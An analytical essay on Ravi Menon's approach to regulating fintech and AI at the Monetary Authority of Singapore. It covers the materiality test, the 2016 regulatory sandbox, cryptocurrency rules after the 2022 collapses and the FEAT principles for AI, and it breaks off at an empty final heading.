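# Ravi Menon's approach to regulating fintech and artificial intelligence

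## Ravi Menon, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the argument for waiting

Ravi Menon is a Singaporean public official who headed the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, from 2011 to 2023. During his term, MAS began to promote financial technology, or fintech, which includes mobile payments, online lending, automated investment advice and other uses of software to do the work of banks and brokers. Menon also explained, mostly in speeches, how he thought regulators should treat these technologies. He said regulation "must not front-run innovation". In his view, it should begin when the risk from a new technology becomes material and be no stricter than that risk warrants.

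Before MAS, Menon was a permanent secretary, the highest civil-service rank, at Singapore's trade ministry, and he is now the country's Ambassador for Climate Action, according to the National University of Singapore's profile *Mr Ravi Menon*. He also chairs the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), a non-profit that runs fintech conferences, advises governments and invests in start-ups. The job keeps him close to MAS, which set up the network in October 2024, as Menon said in *Opening Remarks by Ravi Menon* (2024). One of his two deputy chairmen is a deputy managing director of MAS.

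### A regulator that promotes the industry

Australia, Canada and the UK split financial oversight between one agency that checks that firms are sound and another that polices how they treat customers and markets. MAS does both, and it also runs monetary policy and has a duty to develop Singapore as a financial centre. Menon defended this combination in *Smart regulation and sustainable insurance growth* (2015), a speech to the Insurance Institute of London. He argued that a small country has few experts and a single agency can share them. During the 2008 crisis, he said, the exchange between MAS's central bankers and its supervisors helped it keep up with events. He also argued that a financial sector can be safe and still fail the businesses and households it exists to serve, and that one organisation with a shared purpose balances safety and development better than separate agencies whose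 goals may conflict. He still called financial stability "our overriding objective".

An agency that wants an industry to grow, though, has a reason to notice its dangers late, even if its officials act in good faith. MAS had committed S$225 million over five years to building up fintech, and officials who have spent that money will be reluctant to say that the industry needs restraint. *Many Regulators Are Aloof at Best* (finews.asia, 2023) reports that in October 2023, shortly before he retired, Menon thanked financial firms for a "special" relationship with MAS and contrasted it with regulators elsewhere who were "aloof at best and hostile at worst". A critic could cite that remark as evidence that MAS was too close to the industry.

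In the IMF's *Singapore Financial System Stability Assessment* (2019), IMF staff thought MAS had struck a good balance between promoting innovation and protecting stability and investors, but they urged vigilance. They also wanted MAS to make clear that it could demand advance notice of major outsourcing deals from any bank whose handling of outsourcing risk did not satisfy it. Singapore had by then amended the law governing MAS so that supervision prevails over development whenever the two conflict. The amendment helps once officials have recognised a conflict, but it does much less to help them decide whether a risk is serious enough to count, and Menon's approach to fintech depends mostly on that decision.

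### Principles, prescriptions and risk

Principles-based regulation states the aims or standards a firm must meet and leaves the firm to choose how. For example, the 2009 fair dealing guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) make a firm's board and senior managers responsible for treating customers fairly, without prescribing how to conduct each sale. Prescriptive regulation specifies the steps, documents or limits a firm must follow. Under Singapore's 80% loan-to-value limit on housing loans, a bank could lend at most S$800,000 against a flat worth S$1 million, however reliable it thought the borrower. Both examples appear in MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010), a policy paper from the year before Menon took charge. In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), the law professor Julia Black illustrates the distinction by comparing a duty to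 drive at a reasonable speed with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour.

Risk-based regulation is stricter for activities that could cause more harm. For instance, a regulator might demand more of a bank whose collapse would disrupt the whole financial system than of a small bank with the same licence. The extra demand could be a fixed number or a broad duty, so regulation can be risk-based whether it uses prescriptions or principles.

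Under the 2010 paper's rule of thumb, MAS would tend to write prescriptive rules where firms' incentives ran against the regulator's aims. It would lean on principles where the incentives matched and where practices varied too much, or were too hard to observe, for inspectors to use a checklist.

Menon inherited this mixture. In London in 2015 he called it "smart regulation", which he described as MAS's approach "or at least our goal"; he did not call it principles-based. MAS would follow international standards but adjust them to local risks. It would supervise each firm closely, "if necessary" intrusively. It would also concentrate on outcomes "rather than prescribed checklists", telling firms what it wanted to see and letting them choose methods that made business sense. Close supervision made that freedom possible, because, Menon argued, the more MAS could learn about a firm from inspections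 and stress tests (exercises that estimate how the firm would fare in a crisis), the less it needed uniform rules meant to cover every risk.

### The argument of 2016

Menon applied this thinking to new technology in two speeches the following year, *FinTech* (2016), given in April, and *Singapore's FinTech journey* (2016), given in November at the first Singapore FinTech Festival. The conclusion is simple, but it depends on several independent premises.

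Menon began by warning that rules introduced too soon may stifle innovation and keep people from adopting a useful technology. He presented this as a possibility and did not, in either speech, name a technology that early rules had stopped. The premise is plausible, because officials who write rules before they understand a new product will probably write rules that suit the product it replaces. But the case for waiting depends on this loss usually being greater than the harm people suffer while the regulator waits, which Menon did not try to show.

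The regulator must meanwhile "run alongside" innovation, keeping up with what firms are building and repeatedly asking whether to step in or let things develop. Menon gave cloud computing as an example. MAS had traditionally dealt only with the financial firms it regulated, not their suppliers. As cloud services spread, some fell short of its data protection requirements, so MAS explained its concerns directly to the cloud companies. The companies came back with services that met those concerns, and Menon said MAS modified some of its own requirements in return.

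The next step is the materiality test, under which regulation starts only when a technology's risk "becomes material or crosses a threshold". Menon gave no figure for the threshold in either speech. The weight of the rules should then be proportionate to the size of the risk.

The remaining premise is that new technologies often reduce old risks, and Menon wanted regulators to count those reductions too. His example was the distributed ledger, a shared record of transactions that every participant holds a copy of. An attacker cannot bring the system down by destroying one copy, and faster settlement leaves less time for one side of a trade to default. But copying all the data to every participant endangers privacy, and attackers may be able to load malicious software onto a public ledger. By November he had drawn a general principle from the example, that regulators should encourage the uses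 that reduce risk and restrain the new risks. A regulator who subtracts the risks a technology removes will reach the threshold later than one who counts only the risks it adds.

Menon's *Financial regulation* (2017), a speech to a conference of Australia's securities regulator, shows more clearly how he handled uncertainty. He said that robo-advisers, programs that recommend and rebalance investment portfolios, might make money laundering easier to catch but also raise the danger of runaway algorithms and stolen customer data. Regulators did not know enough to say whether the failure of one robo-adviser could spread to others and set off a fire sale. He nonetheless warned them against "too pre-emptive an approach" and against a tendency to imagine the worst.

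The same ignorance could equally be a reason to set limits early. Which view is right depends on how the harm develops. If it grows with the number of customers, an attentive regulator can see it coming and act in time. But if it comes suddenly, because many programs sell at the same moment, the risk may never be both visibly material and still containable.

### Peer-to-peer lenders, small payments and banks

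Menon's main example in April 2016, peer-to-peer lending, was of the gradual kind. Peer-to-peer platforms let people lend to one another online without a bank in between. MAS supervises bank lending closely because, Menon said, banks take deposits, and when a bank gets into trouble the consequences spread through the financial system. A platform that takes no deposits does not pose that danger, and MAS left such platforms unregulated. It might consider rules if they became very large and began to threaten the system.

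Online payment services got similar treatment. Most handled small sums, often for internet shopping, and MAS did not automatically regulate them. It regulated larger ones that crossed "the materiality and other thresholds", but under payments and remittance laws rather than the Banking Act, with what Menon called its "whole kitchen sink" of capital and liquidity requirements. In November he announced a plan to replace overlapping payments laws with a single licence, under which a firm would meet only the rules for the payment services it offered. This is activity-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what a firm does rather than what kind of firm it is. He admitted that the fit was imperfect in the meantime, and that MAS often had to improvise with laws written for other purposes.

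The example supports the argument well for danger to the financial system, which grows with a platform's size, because size is easy to observe. But earlier in the same speech, Menon had listed consumer protection and fraud among the issues that peer-to-peer lending raises, and both can arise on small platforms. If someone lost her savings on a fraudulent platform with five hundred users, the threshold in the example would hardly reflect her loss, because it measures danger to the financial system.

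### Where he favoured binding rules

Menon still supported some hard rules. In *Singapore's Approach To The Regulation Of Capital Markets*, Menon (2011) defended laws that require securities firms to keep customers' assets separate from their own money, and require listed companies to promptly publish any news likely to move their share price. Three further cases are harder to reconcile with the argument for waiting.

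The first is insurance. In 2005, six years before Menon took over, MAS introduced risk-based capital requirements, which make insurers hold more capital against losses when they take more risk. There was no international capital standard for insurers, and most other countries had no such rules. Menon's *Global regulatory reforms* (2013) called the missing global standard a gap that needed filling, and in London in 2015 he praised MAS's decision. So he thought a regulator could move well ahead of its peers. The decision still fits the materiality test, because the danger of an insurer running out of money was old and well understood. It also fits proportionality, because MAS exempted captive insurers, which mainly cover their own parent companies, on the ground that their failure would do little damage to anyone else.

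MAS's response to money laundering involved enforcement more than rule-making. Menon told the Australian conference in 2017 that MAS had shut down two banks and fined several others for weak controls, and that courts had sentenced individuals. The firms were already licensed and bound by existing obligations, so MAS did not have to decide when to begin regulating. The closures show that Menon's preference for light rules on new technology did not extend to light penalties for banks that broke existing rules.

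Cyber security is the hardest case to reconcile with the peer-to-peer example. In *Can the three musketeers click?*, a lecture in Paris, Menon (2019) said that banks' critical computer systems could have no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime a year, and that banks had to report any significant cyber incident to MAS within one hour. He then announced that MAS would soon impose "cyber hygiene" rules on every financial institution in Singapore, however small. The rules would require prompt security patches, anti-virus software, secured administrator accounts, controls at the edge of the network, and multi-factor authentication for staff who access confidential data over the internet. These requirements are prescriptive, yet in the same lecture he presented MAS's FEAT principles for artificial intelligence (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) as deliberately non-prescriptive.

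His reason was that financial firms are connected. An attacker who gets into a small firm may reach larger ones through it, so a firm's size is a poor guide to the damage its weakness can cause. A few simple precautions would also prevent most incidents, so the rules were a small burden relative to their benefit. Menon kept the rules somewhat proportionate by asking more of banks than of other firms, but he did not exempt small firms. No international standard existed, and he did not wait for one. A lending platform could be left alone because it was small, but a small firm still had to patch its servers. The two cases suggest that the materiality test depends on how well the regulator understands the way a particular harm spreads.

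### The criticism after 2008 and Menon's reply

Principles-based regulation was most fashionable just before the 2008 financial crisis, above all in Britain, where the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was known for it. One of the two weaknesses Black describes is uncertainty. A firm with a duty to act "fairly" has to work out what that means case by case, and it faces what she calls interpretive risk, the chance that a regulator or court will later disagree. If the regulator punishes every such mistake, firms will plead for detailed rules until little is left of the principles. The FSA's principles already came with several thousand pages of rules.

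The other weakness is that the approach relies on firms' good faith. It gives them part of the responsibility for meeting the regulator's aims, and after the crisis its critics saw it as light-touch regulation that had trusted firms too much. Black adds that detailed rules did not work particularly well either, so the crisis is weak evidence that more of them would have prevented it. Her account is also relevant to the double role of MAS. Before the crisis, London used principles-based regulation to compete with New York for financial business, and a regulator that uses its approach to attract business is badly placed to notice that approach's faults.

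In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", according to extracts in the law firm Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009). The FSA would now judge firms by the results of their decisions and challenge senior managers' judgements before harm occurred. It was hiring 280 more specialists and supervisors, a 30% increase in capacity. Sants insisted that the FSA had adapted its old approach and "not jettisoned it", as quoted in *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*.

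The approach Menon defended in 2015 looks much more like this revised British model than the one that failed. In *Building a culture of trust in the financial industry*, Menon (2015) said MAS preferred intensive supervision to an "overly prescriptive" approach, because firms differ too much for uniform rules to catch their particular risks. One of his examples was bankers' pay. Some countries had capped bonuses, but MAS set no cap because firms could get round one and it might have side effects. It instead required executives' pay to reflect the risks a bank was taking and how long those risks would last, and its supervisors looked at how each firm actually decided what to pay people. The London speech also partly answers the concern about uncertainty. MAS consulted firms on proposed rules and sometimes drafted them with the industry, so that firms understood what it wanted.

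The rest of Menon's reply was about culture. He argued that rules from outside can do only so much to give a firm good values, and that bankers should ask whether something is right as well as whether it is legal. This half of his reply is weaker, and he supplied some of the evidence against it himself. Singapore's corporate governance code lets listed companies depart from its recommendations if they explain why, but in *Corporate governance*, Menon (2012) complained that the explanations were often uninformative. One company with too few independent directors had said only that its board had "an independent element". Seven years later, in *Strengthening trust in finance*, Menon (2019) reported that MAS supervisors had interviewed staff of all ranks at selected financial firms and found that conduct was uneven and that many firms struggled even to say what their conduct risks were.

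Supervision does not depend on good intentions in the same way, but it can miss things. In 2015 it emerged that money linked to 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, had passed through Singapore's banks, which Menon called "a rude awakening" in the 2019 speech. The banks were licensed, and their supervisors prided themselves on close inspection.

MAS can use inspections and talks with the board only at firms it already supervises, a further difficulty that Menon did not address in his speeches on culture. In April 2016 he proposed the materiality test specifically for innovation "in the unregulated sector", where a start-up below the threshold has no supervisor to read its accounts or question its managers. In that sector, MAS depended on what it could learn by running alongside innovation. One of the ways Menon proposed to do this was the regulatory sandbox, a live trial of a new product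 within limits agreed with the regulator.

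## The 2016 regulatory sandbox and the test of cryptocurrency

MAS launched its regulatory sandbox in June 2016 to learn about risks from live trials small enough for a failure to do little harm. Even a regulator that waits until a risk is material has to find out what the risk is, and laboratory tests reveal only part of it because real customers make mistakes that a firm's own testers may not think of. In November 2016, Menon said the sandbox would let experiments go ahead when nobody could foresee every risk or meet every rule at the outset, and would let them fail "safely and cheaply". A year later, in *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*, Menon (2017) said it was meant for areas where regulators "will never know enough".

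The sandbox also dealt with a problem caused by MAS's own rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016) describe a start-up that cannot yet meet licence conditions and so drops its idea or launches it abroad. For such a firm, the sandbox relaxes existing rules, whereas the materiality test concerns when to apply rules to a new technology. The guidelines cover services that MAS regulates or is likely to regulate, so a lending platform small enough for MAS to leave alone has little reason to apply, which limits what MAS can learn from the sandbox.

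### From application to exit

Any firm may apply to the sandbox, including a bank, a start-up or a company that supplies either. It must already have tested its product in a laboratory and know which laws cover it. The product must use new technology, or use existing technology in a new way, and it must solve a problem or benefit consumers or the industry. The firm must also intend, and be able, to offer the product widely in Singapore after leaving the sandbox. This last condition reflects MAS's duty to develop the financial centre more than its duty to supervise it.

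The firm proposes limits for its trial, such as start and end dates, the type and number of customers, and a cap on transactions or on the cash it holds. It must estimate the largest loss the trial could cause, including knock-on effects, and plan how it will handle complaints and wind up. In the guidelines' example, a start-up with $1 million of funding tries its service on 50 customers for six months. MAS aims to tell applicants within 21 working days whether they look suitable, but it sets no deadline for the full assessment.

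MAS then decides which rules to relax for that firm. It will consider waiving requirements on capital, liquid assets, track record and management experience, as well as its guidelines on technology risk and outsourcing. It intends to keep its rules on customer confidentiality, the honesty of the people in charge, the handling of customers' money, and money laundering.

This distinction is sensible because a firm can steal from its first customer, whereas a shortage of capital does more damage as the firm grows, so a cap on customers can partly replace a capital rule. The sandbox therefore offers some protection against small fraudulent platforms that a size threshold would miss, but only if they apply to join. Customers still bear some risk. A firm must meet its obligations to them before it leaves the sandbox, but it may not have the money if MAS has waived its capital requirement. The firm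 must tell customers that they are in a trial, and they must acknowledge that they have read and understood the main risks.

The rules that MAS relaxed for the trial apply again on the end date, unless MAS grants an extension. To launch more widely, the firm must show that the trial achieved its aims and comply in full with the ordinary rules. Otherwise it has to stop. MAS can also end a trial early if the firm breaches a condition, and a trial ends if the firm finds a serious flaw that it cannot fix in time. A product that works well might therefore still not reach the market if its maker cannot raise the capital that a licence requires.

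### PolicyPal's six months

PolicyPal, founded in April 2016, was the first start-up to complete the sandbox process. Its app let customers photograph their insurance policies, then read the documents and pointed out duplicate or insufficient cover. Customers could also buy new policies through it. According to OpenGov Asia's report on a speech by the minister Ong Ye Kung in November 2017, PolicyPal could not meet MAS's licensing criteria on track record and finances, and its technology was untested. MAS gave it exemptions and let it test the app with a limited number of real customers.

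The trial ran from 2 March to 31 August 2017, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *MAS approves first fintech sandbox user*. Fintech News Singapore (2017) reported that PolicyPal began business the next day as a registered insurance broker, through a subsidiary. Neither report of its graduation mentions how many customers took part, how often the software misread a policy, or whether anyone bought unsuitable cover. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how well the app served the people who tried it.

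MAS set different limits for iSTOX, a marketplace for securities recorded on a distributed ledger, restricting the size of the issues it could host and the number of investors it could accept. Fintech News Singapore's *DLT-Based Capital Markets Platform iSTOX Graduates MAS' Sandbox* (2020) reported that both restrictions ended when MAS licensed the platform in February 2020. By then iSTOX had issued and traded a security, according to the company's own timeline in ADDX's *iSTOX graduates from MAS regulatory sandbox* (2020).

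### A slow process with few entrants

In March 2017 Menon called the sandbox "itself an experiment for regulators" and compared MAS's version with three others. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority admitted firms in two groups a year, while MAS took applications at any time. Both accepted established financial firms as well as start-ups. Hong Kong's monetary authority admitted only institutions it had already authorised, and Australia's securities regulator admitted only start-ups.

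The Australian scheme differed most from MAS's. A start-up that met certain consumer protection conditions only had to notify the regulator before testing one of a specified set of services on up to 100 clients for 12 months. MAS had chosen to assess each application so that it could understand the business and set limits to suit it. But Menon admitted that this was proving "quite time-consuming" and might delay the launch of products, and he wanted to study how the Australian approach worked.

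MAS introduced a similar scheme, Sandbox Express, in August 2019. A firm accepts limits that MAS has set in advance and can begin testing within 21 days of applying, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2019). As of January 2020, the scheme covered only insurance broking and the running of organised markets, according to MAS's *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2020). BondEvalue, which lets investors buy bonds in smaller denominations, was one of the firms that used it, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *BondEvalue*. MAS can set limits in advance only for risks it already understands, so the faster route helps firms more than it helps MAS learn.

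In January 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) added Sandbox Plus, which it presented as one-stop help for firms introducing new regulated products. Nearly four years later it had approved no applicants under the scheme. Most applicants had proposed technology that already existed in Singapore, according to MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Statistics* (2025).

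Few firms have entered the sandbox. MAS had received more than 30 applications by November 2017, and OpenGov Asia reported that half of those firms did not need the sandbox and could launch straight away. By October 2025, according to the parliamentary reply, MAS had accepted 19 firms, of which 15 had graduated and obtained licences, though one of those 15 had since closed. The median application took about three months, including the time applicants spent answering MAS's questions.

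A high graduation rate could mean that the trials prepared firms well, or that MAS admitted only firms likely to succeed. If the sandbox's purpose is to learn about uncertain products, some failures are a good sign. Menon said of a failed experiment that "we all learn something".

### What sandboxes do for firms

The best evidence on the effects of a sandbox comes from Britain. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied how entering the FCA's sandbox affected how much money young firms raised. Three of the four economists worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Firms entered the sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the economists could compare firms already inside with those that would enter later. This is fairer than a comparison with start-ups in general, because the FCA judged all of these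 firms good enough to admit.

Their main sample contained 56 firms. Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or roughly US$700,000 on an average deal. It also increased the chance of raising any capital in a given quarter by about three percentage points, against an average of 6%. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same results. The 15% is less exact than it looks because firms raised nothing in most quarters, and the economists' formula combines the greater chance of raising money with the larger sums raised.

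The increase began soon after entry and faded after about two years. It was greatest for small and young firms, about which investors know least, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that investors treated admission as a sign of quality and that the FCA's staff saved firms some of the cost of working out the rules. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that entrants were more likely to survive and to patent inventions. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found benefits for the wider British fintech industry.

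None of these outcomes measures whether customers were better or worse off. The 2020 paper acknowledges that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. A regulator's apparent endorsement could even harm customers if it persuades them, as well as investors, to trust a poor product.

The results may not carry over to Singapore either. The FCA accepted 153 of 443 applications in its first six rounds, between 2016 and 2020 (FCA, 2026). MAS's 19 entrants over nine years are too few for a similar comparison, and MAS assesses and admits firms differently.

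### Virtual currencies and the payments law

Cryptocurrency is a harder test of Menon's rule about timing, and MAS dealt with it almost entirely outside the sandbox. In September 2023 MAS said no firm had qualified for the sandbox as a cryptocurrency payment provider, according to Newsio's *Singapore regulatory sandbox lacks qualified crypto payment providers* (2023). MAS was replying to a letter in the *Financial Times* that criticised Singapore for giving crypto companies access to its interbank transfer system.

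In November 2017 Menon said that MAS did not regulate virtual currencies and welcomed them because they might make financial transactions cheaper. It would instead regulate the activities around them that posed specific risks, and he named two. Anonymous transactions could help criminals launder money, so firms providing virtual currency services would have to follow anti-money-laundering rules. Some companies were also selling tokens that worked like shares or bonds, and those sales would have to comply with securities law. He did not mention the risk that a trading platform might lose its customers' money.

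This was the activity-based approach he had announced for payments a year earlier. He argued that fintech was splitting financial services into separate pieces, so regulators might have to "unbundle" their rules as well. The resulting Payment Services Act took effect on 28 January 2020. It covers seven services, including issuing e-wallets, transferring money abroad and dealing in cryptocurrency.

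The act also set figures for the threshold that Menon had left open in 2016. A payment firm needs the more demanding of two licences if it handles more than S$3 million a month in one service, or S$6 million across several. MAS at first concentrated on money laundering and technology risk when regulating cryptocurrency firms. The act required large e-wallet companies to safeguard their customers' money, but did not yet require equivalent protection for customers' cryptocurrency.

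MAS was strict about whom it licensed. Fintech News Singapore reported that it has approved 37 cryptocurrency firms out of nearly 300 applicants since 2020, and that most of the rest failed or withdrew. However, firms already operating when the act took effect could apply for a temporary exemption and keep trading while MAS considered their applications.

### The failures of 2022

In May 2022 TerraUSD, a cryptocurrency designed to stay at one US dollar, collapsed together with its sister token, Luna. Holders lost about US$40 billion. Terraform Labs, the company behind both tokens, was registered in Singapore. The collapse helped bring down Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that had operated from Singapore. That summer, two crypto lenders with Singapore operations, Vauld and Hodlnaut, stopped customers from withdrawing their money.

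That July, Menon argued that the companies in the news had little to do with Singapore's regulation of cryptocurrency. Terraform had neither held a MAS licence nor applied for one. Three Arrows had registered as a fund manager under a different law, and MAS had reprimanded it in June for providing false information and managing more money than its registration allowed. The argument is weaker for Hodlnaut, which froze withdrawals in August, because MAS had given it approval in principle that March and only later rescinded it.

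Later in August Menon gave a speech titled "Yes to Digital Asset Innovation, No to Cryptocurrency Speculation". He still supported using distributed ledgers to trade and settle assets, but he said that cryptocurrencies had become objects of speculation and were unsuitable for the general public. MAS was considering ways to make retail trading harder, such as testing whether customers understood the risks and restricting their use of borrowed money. He thought a ban would probably fail, because people could easily trade on foreign platforms.

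MAS proposed detailed rules for cryptocurrency firms in October 2022, shortly before the exchange FTX collapsed, and settled most of them in 2023. The firms would have to hold customers' assets in trust, separate from their own. They could not offer retail customers credit, leverage or rewards for trading, or accept their locally issued credit cards as payment. By November 2023, near the end of his term, Menon was saying that private cryptocurrencies had failed as money.

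Menon's principles had changed less than his tone. In 2017 he welcomed cryptocurrency as a cheap way to pay, and in 2022 he objected that people were mostly using it to gamble. He had misjudged how people would use it, which is the sort of mistake a regulator who waits is supposed to notice and correct.

### Was the threshold recognised too late?

On a favourable reading, MAS noticed the dangers of cryptocurrency. It dealt with money laundering early, because that danger was already clear. In December 2017 it warned the public about the risk of heavy losses, and in January 2022, four months before TerraUSD collapsed, it told cryptocurrency firms to stop advertising to the general public. The cryptocurrency failures did not destabilise Singapore's banks. Earlier rules for local trading platforms would have done little for most TerraUSD holders, who lived in other countries and bought it elsewhere.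 If the threshold is danger to the financial system, cryptocurrency in Singapore never clearly crossed it.

On a critical reading, MAS imposed its main protections for retail customers only after many people had lost money. The delay is harder to defend because keeping customers' assets separate from a firm's own is an old precaution against the firm losing them, and did not depend on anything MAS learned in 2022. Menon had defended the same requirement for securities firms in 2011. The rule would also have left firms free to develop the payment technology that he welcomed.

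MAS was also slow to close gaps it already knew about. In April 2022, a month before TerraUSD collapsed, Singapore's parliament passed a law allowing MAS to license cryptocurrency firms that operated from Singapore but served only customers abroad, but those provisions did not take effect until June 2025. The temporary exemptions also lasted a long time. Tokenize Xchange, a platform trading under one, announced its closure in 2025 after MAS rejected its licence application. MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On The Ceasing Of Operations* (2025) responded to an opposition member of parliament's question about how many customers the closure had affected and how they could recover their money.

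The critical reading is therefore more convincing on consumer protection, though the favourable one is convincing on financial stability. Menon's argument for waiting is strongest when a regulator does not yet understand a risk. In 2017, MAS understood an important part of the risk and had a suitable rule in its securities law, but it treated the asset's novelty as a reason to wait.

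## What Menon has said about artificial intelligence

Menon began with funding, announcing a S$27 million grant for AI and data analytics in November 2017, in the festival speech in which he welcomed virtual currencies. The money was to come from MAS's existing fintech budget and would help financial institutions adopt the technology and help their staff learn to use it. He announced no rules for AI, and used virtual currencies and payments as his examples when he argued for thresholds and activity-based rules.

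Funding a technology before regulating it fits the 2016 argument that early rules may stifle something useful. Some of the spending could also teach MAS about the risks. Menon's *Singapore FinTech* (2018) reported more than 30 applications for the grant, and calls for research on subjects that included explainable AI, meaning models whose results a person can explain. MAS was also starting to use AI itself, and in 2017 it was working on a system to search the 3,000 reports of suspicious transactions that financial firms file each month.

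### A crash imagined from 2028

In June 2018, at a symposium at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Menon spoke as if the year were 2028 and looked back on two decades of financial regulation. This fictional account contains his most detailed description of what AI might do to finance.

In his story, an AI trading algorithm runs out of control in August 2022 and brings down an American hedge fund called Smart Money. Other firms' trading programs have been learning from one another, so they react alike. Programs across America, Europe and Asia quickly sell risky assets, and the turbulence spreads from shares to bonds, commodities and currencies. Investors have always moved in herds, Menon said, but herds of robots had proved "far more deadly". After the crash, the international body of securities regulators makes exchanges adopt mechanisms to manage extreme volatility. Some regulators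 also start using AI to spot dangerous trading patterns early and trigger circuit breakers, which pause trading.

Menon's fictional scenario also includes two problems that develop more slowly than the crash. One is that boards and senior managers struggle to validate models that keep learning. A bank can check a conventional model by back-testing it, which means running it on past data and comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model keeps changing, a good result last month is weak evidence of how it will behave next month. Menon offered no solution to this problem, even within the scenario.

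In the story, lending and insurance models exclude whole groups of people. A model might find that some combination of gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality predicts losses. Menon asked how much of such a pattern would be real and how much would come from social biases the model had learned. He also asked whether the discrimination would be socially acceptable even if the data were unbiased. Regulators in many countries in the story are still discussing guidance with the industry and the public.

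In the story's worst disaster, set in 2023, hackers use AI-enabled malware to steal US$45 billion from more than 500 banks in six weeks. Bank runs follow in several countries, and the world's 20th-largest bank fails despite holding plenty of capital. Regulators agree on international cyber security standards two years later.

Menon closed by saying that everything he had said about the future was "pure imagination", not a forecast or a recommendation by him or MAS. Neither disaster happened on the dates he gave. The speech was not MAS policy, but he said he wanted the scenario to be plausible, so it is fair to ask how well a policy of waiting would work in it.

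Waiting works reasonably well where a technology spreads gradually. In the story, regulators issue guidance on cloud computing as early as 2013 and set standards for distributed ledgers once central banks decide to use them for cross-border payments, and neither step requires a disaster first. A supporter of waiting could add that rules written after a crash at least address a failure that people understand. Menon still recommended a proportionate approach to risk at the end of the speech.

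The trading crash is evidence against waiting, though only limited evidence because it is invented. The harm was sudden, and nothing in the story suggests that a regulator watching for a material risk would have had any warning. The remedy was also known already. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, and regulators added pauses for individual shares after the "flash crash" of 2010, when prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. A regulator in 2018 could have checked that its exchanges had these safeguards without knowing how the next generation of algorithms would work. MAS's delay over customers' cryptocurrency was similar, because the precaution was well established even though the asset was new.

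Menon acted on the cyber part of his warning less than a year later, when he announced the cyber hygiene rules without waiting for a crisis. For AI he chose voluntary principles, which dealt mainly with models that might treat people unfairly and hardly at all with trading programs that might all sell at once.

### The FEAT principles

Menon released the FEAT principles at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 12 November 2018. MAS wrote them with the financial industry, and Menon said he had been told that no regulator and industry had produced such guidance together before. The four headings cover the following:

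- **Fairness.** A firm should not systematically disadvantage a person or group unless it can justify doing so. It should also be able to justify using personal attributes such as gender, and should regularly check its models for accuracy and bias.
- **Ethics.** A firm should hold decisions made with AI to at least the ethical standard it applies to decisions made by people.
- **Accountability.** Someone with suitable authority should approve the use of AI, and the firm answers for models it buys as well as those it builds. Customers should be able to question a decision and ask for a review.
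- **Transparency.** A firm should tell customers that it uses AI and, if they ask, explain what data it used and how the data affected the decision.

The principles are not binding. In his Paris lecture of May 2019, Menon said they were "not prescriptive" and described them as an industry consensus for firms to consult when writing their own policies. At the launch he had called them a "living document" that would change as MAS and the industry learned more. This is the lightest form of principles-based regulation, since firms choose whether to adopt the principles as well as how to meet them.

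In Paris he also listed four problems that he thought finance had to solve. They were privacy, or how to keep personal data confidential; explainability, or how to avoid "black box" results; accountability, or how to hold people responsible for the decisions of self-learning machines; and the acceptability of outcomes, or how to avoid unconscious bias, social exclusion and ethically unacceptable consequences. He argued that firms would not get the "social license" to use AI widely unless the public trusted them to handle it responsibly.

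In 2016 Menon had worried that premature rules would hold back adoption, and he now worried that distrust would. He did not claim in either speech that AI had already caused material harm in Singapore's financial sector, so the FEAT principles did not have to pass the materiality test. In practice, Menon seems to have applied the test only to binding rules and allowed guidance to come earlier.

### A refused loan

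Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application. If the bank follows the FEAT principles, a responsible person has approved the model, and the bank cannot blame the company that sold it. The bank will also tell her which data counted against her if she asks, and review the decision if she challenges it. These protections are particularly useful if the model relied on a mistake in her records.

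Suppose that, among applicants with similar incomes, the model approves 70% of men and 60% of women. The bank should be able to justify the difference, but the principles set no limit on its size and let the bank judge what counts as a justification. The bank might say that women in its past data repaid slightly less often. Menon had asked in San Francisco whether a pattern like that would make discrimination acceptable, and the bank must decide that for itself. If its justification is poor, or it refuses to explain anything, a woman it rejected cannot enforce the principles against it.

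MAS's rule of thumb in 2010 was to prescribe rules where firms' incentives run against its aims, which suggests that this approach leaves the bank too much freedom. Bad loans cost a bank money, so it has good reason to want accurate predictions, but it has much less reason to care if an accurate model excludes a particular group. Principles are therefore better suited to keeping lending models accurate than to preventing exclusion.

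MAS had a reasonable case for leaving the matter open in 2018, because the obvious fixed rules have problems too. A ban on using gender achieves little if the model can infer it from a customer's job or shopping. A rule requiring equal approval rates could push a bank to lend to people who cannot repay. But MAS could have made the procedural parts, such as the explanation and the review, binding without settling what fairness means.

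In Paris, before he came to the risks of AI, Menon described a system that the Chinese insurer Ping An used to detect whether customers were lying about why they wanted to borrow. It looked for subtle changes in facial expression, and Ping An had based it on 30,000 videos of real lending cases. The company said it had reduced credit losses by 60%. Menon presented this as technology making risk management more predictive. He did not ask how often the system wrongly judged an honest customer to be lying, or whether it made that mistake more often with some groups than others. A customer could hardly contest a refusal based on a change in her expression. The FEAT principles do not forbid such a system, so a bank would have to decide for itself whether a facial expression is a justifiable reason to refuse a loan.

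MAS and a group of firms later developed the Veritas toolkits to help firms test their models against the principles. The MindForge consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks* builds on that work. A test can measure the gap between men's and women's approval rates, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable.

### Charging a person

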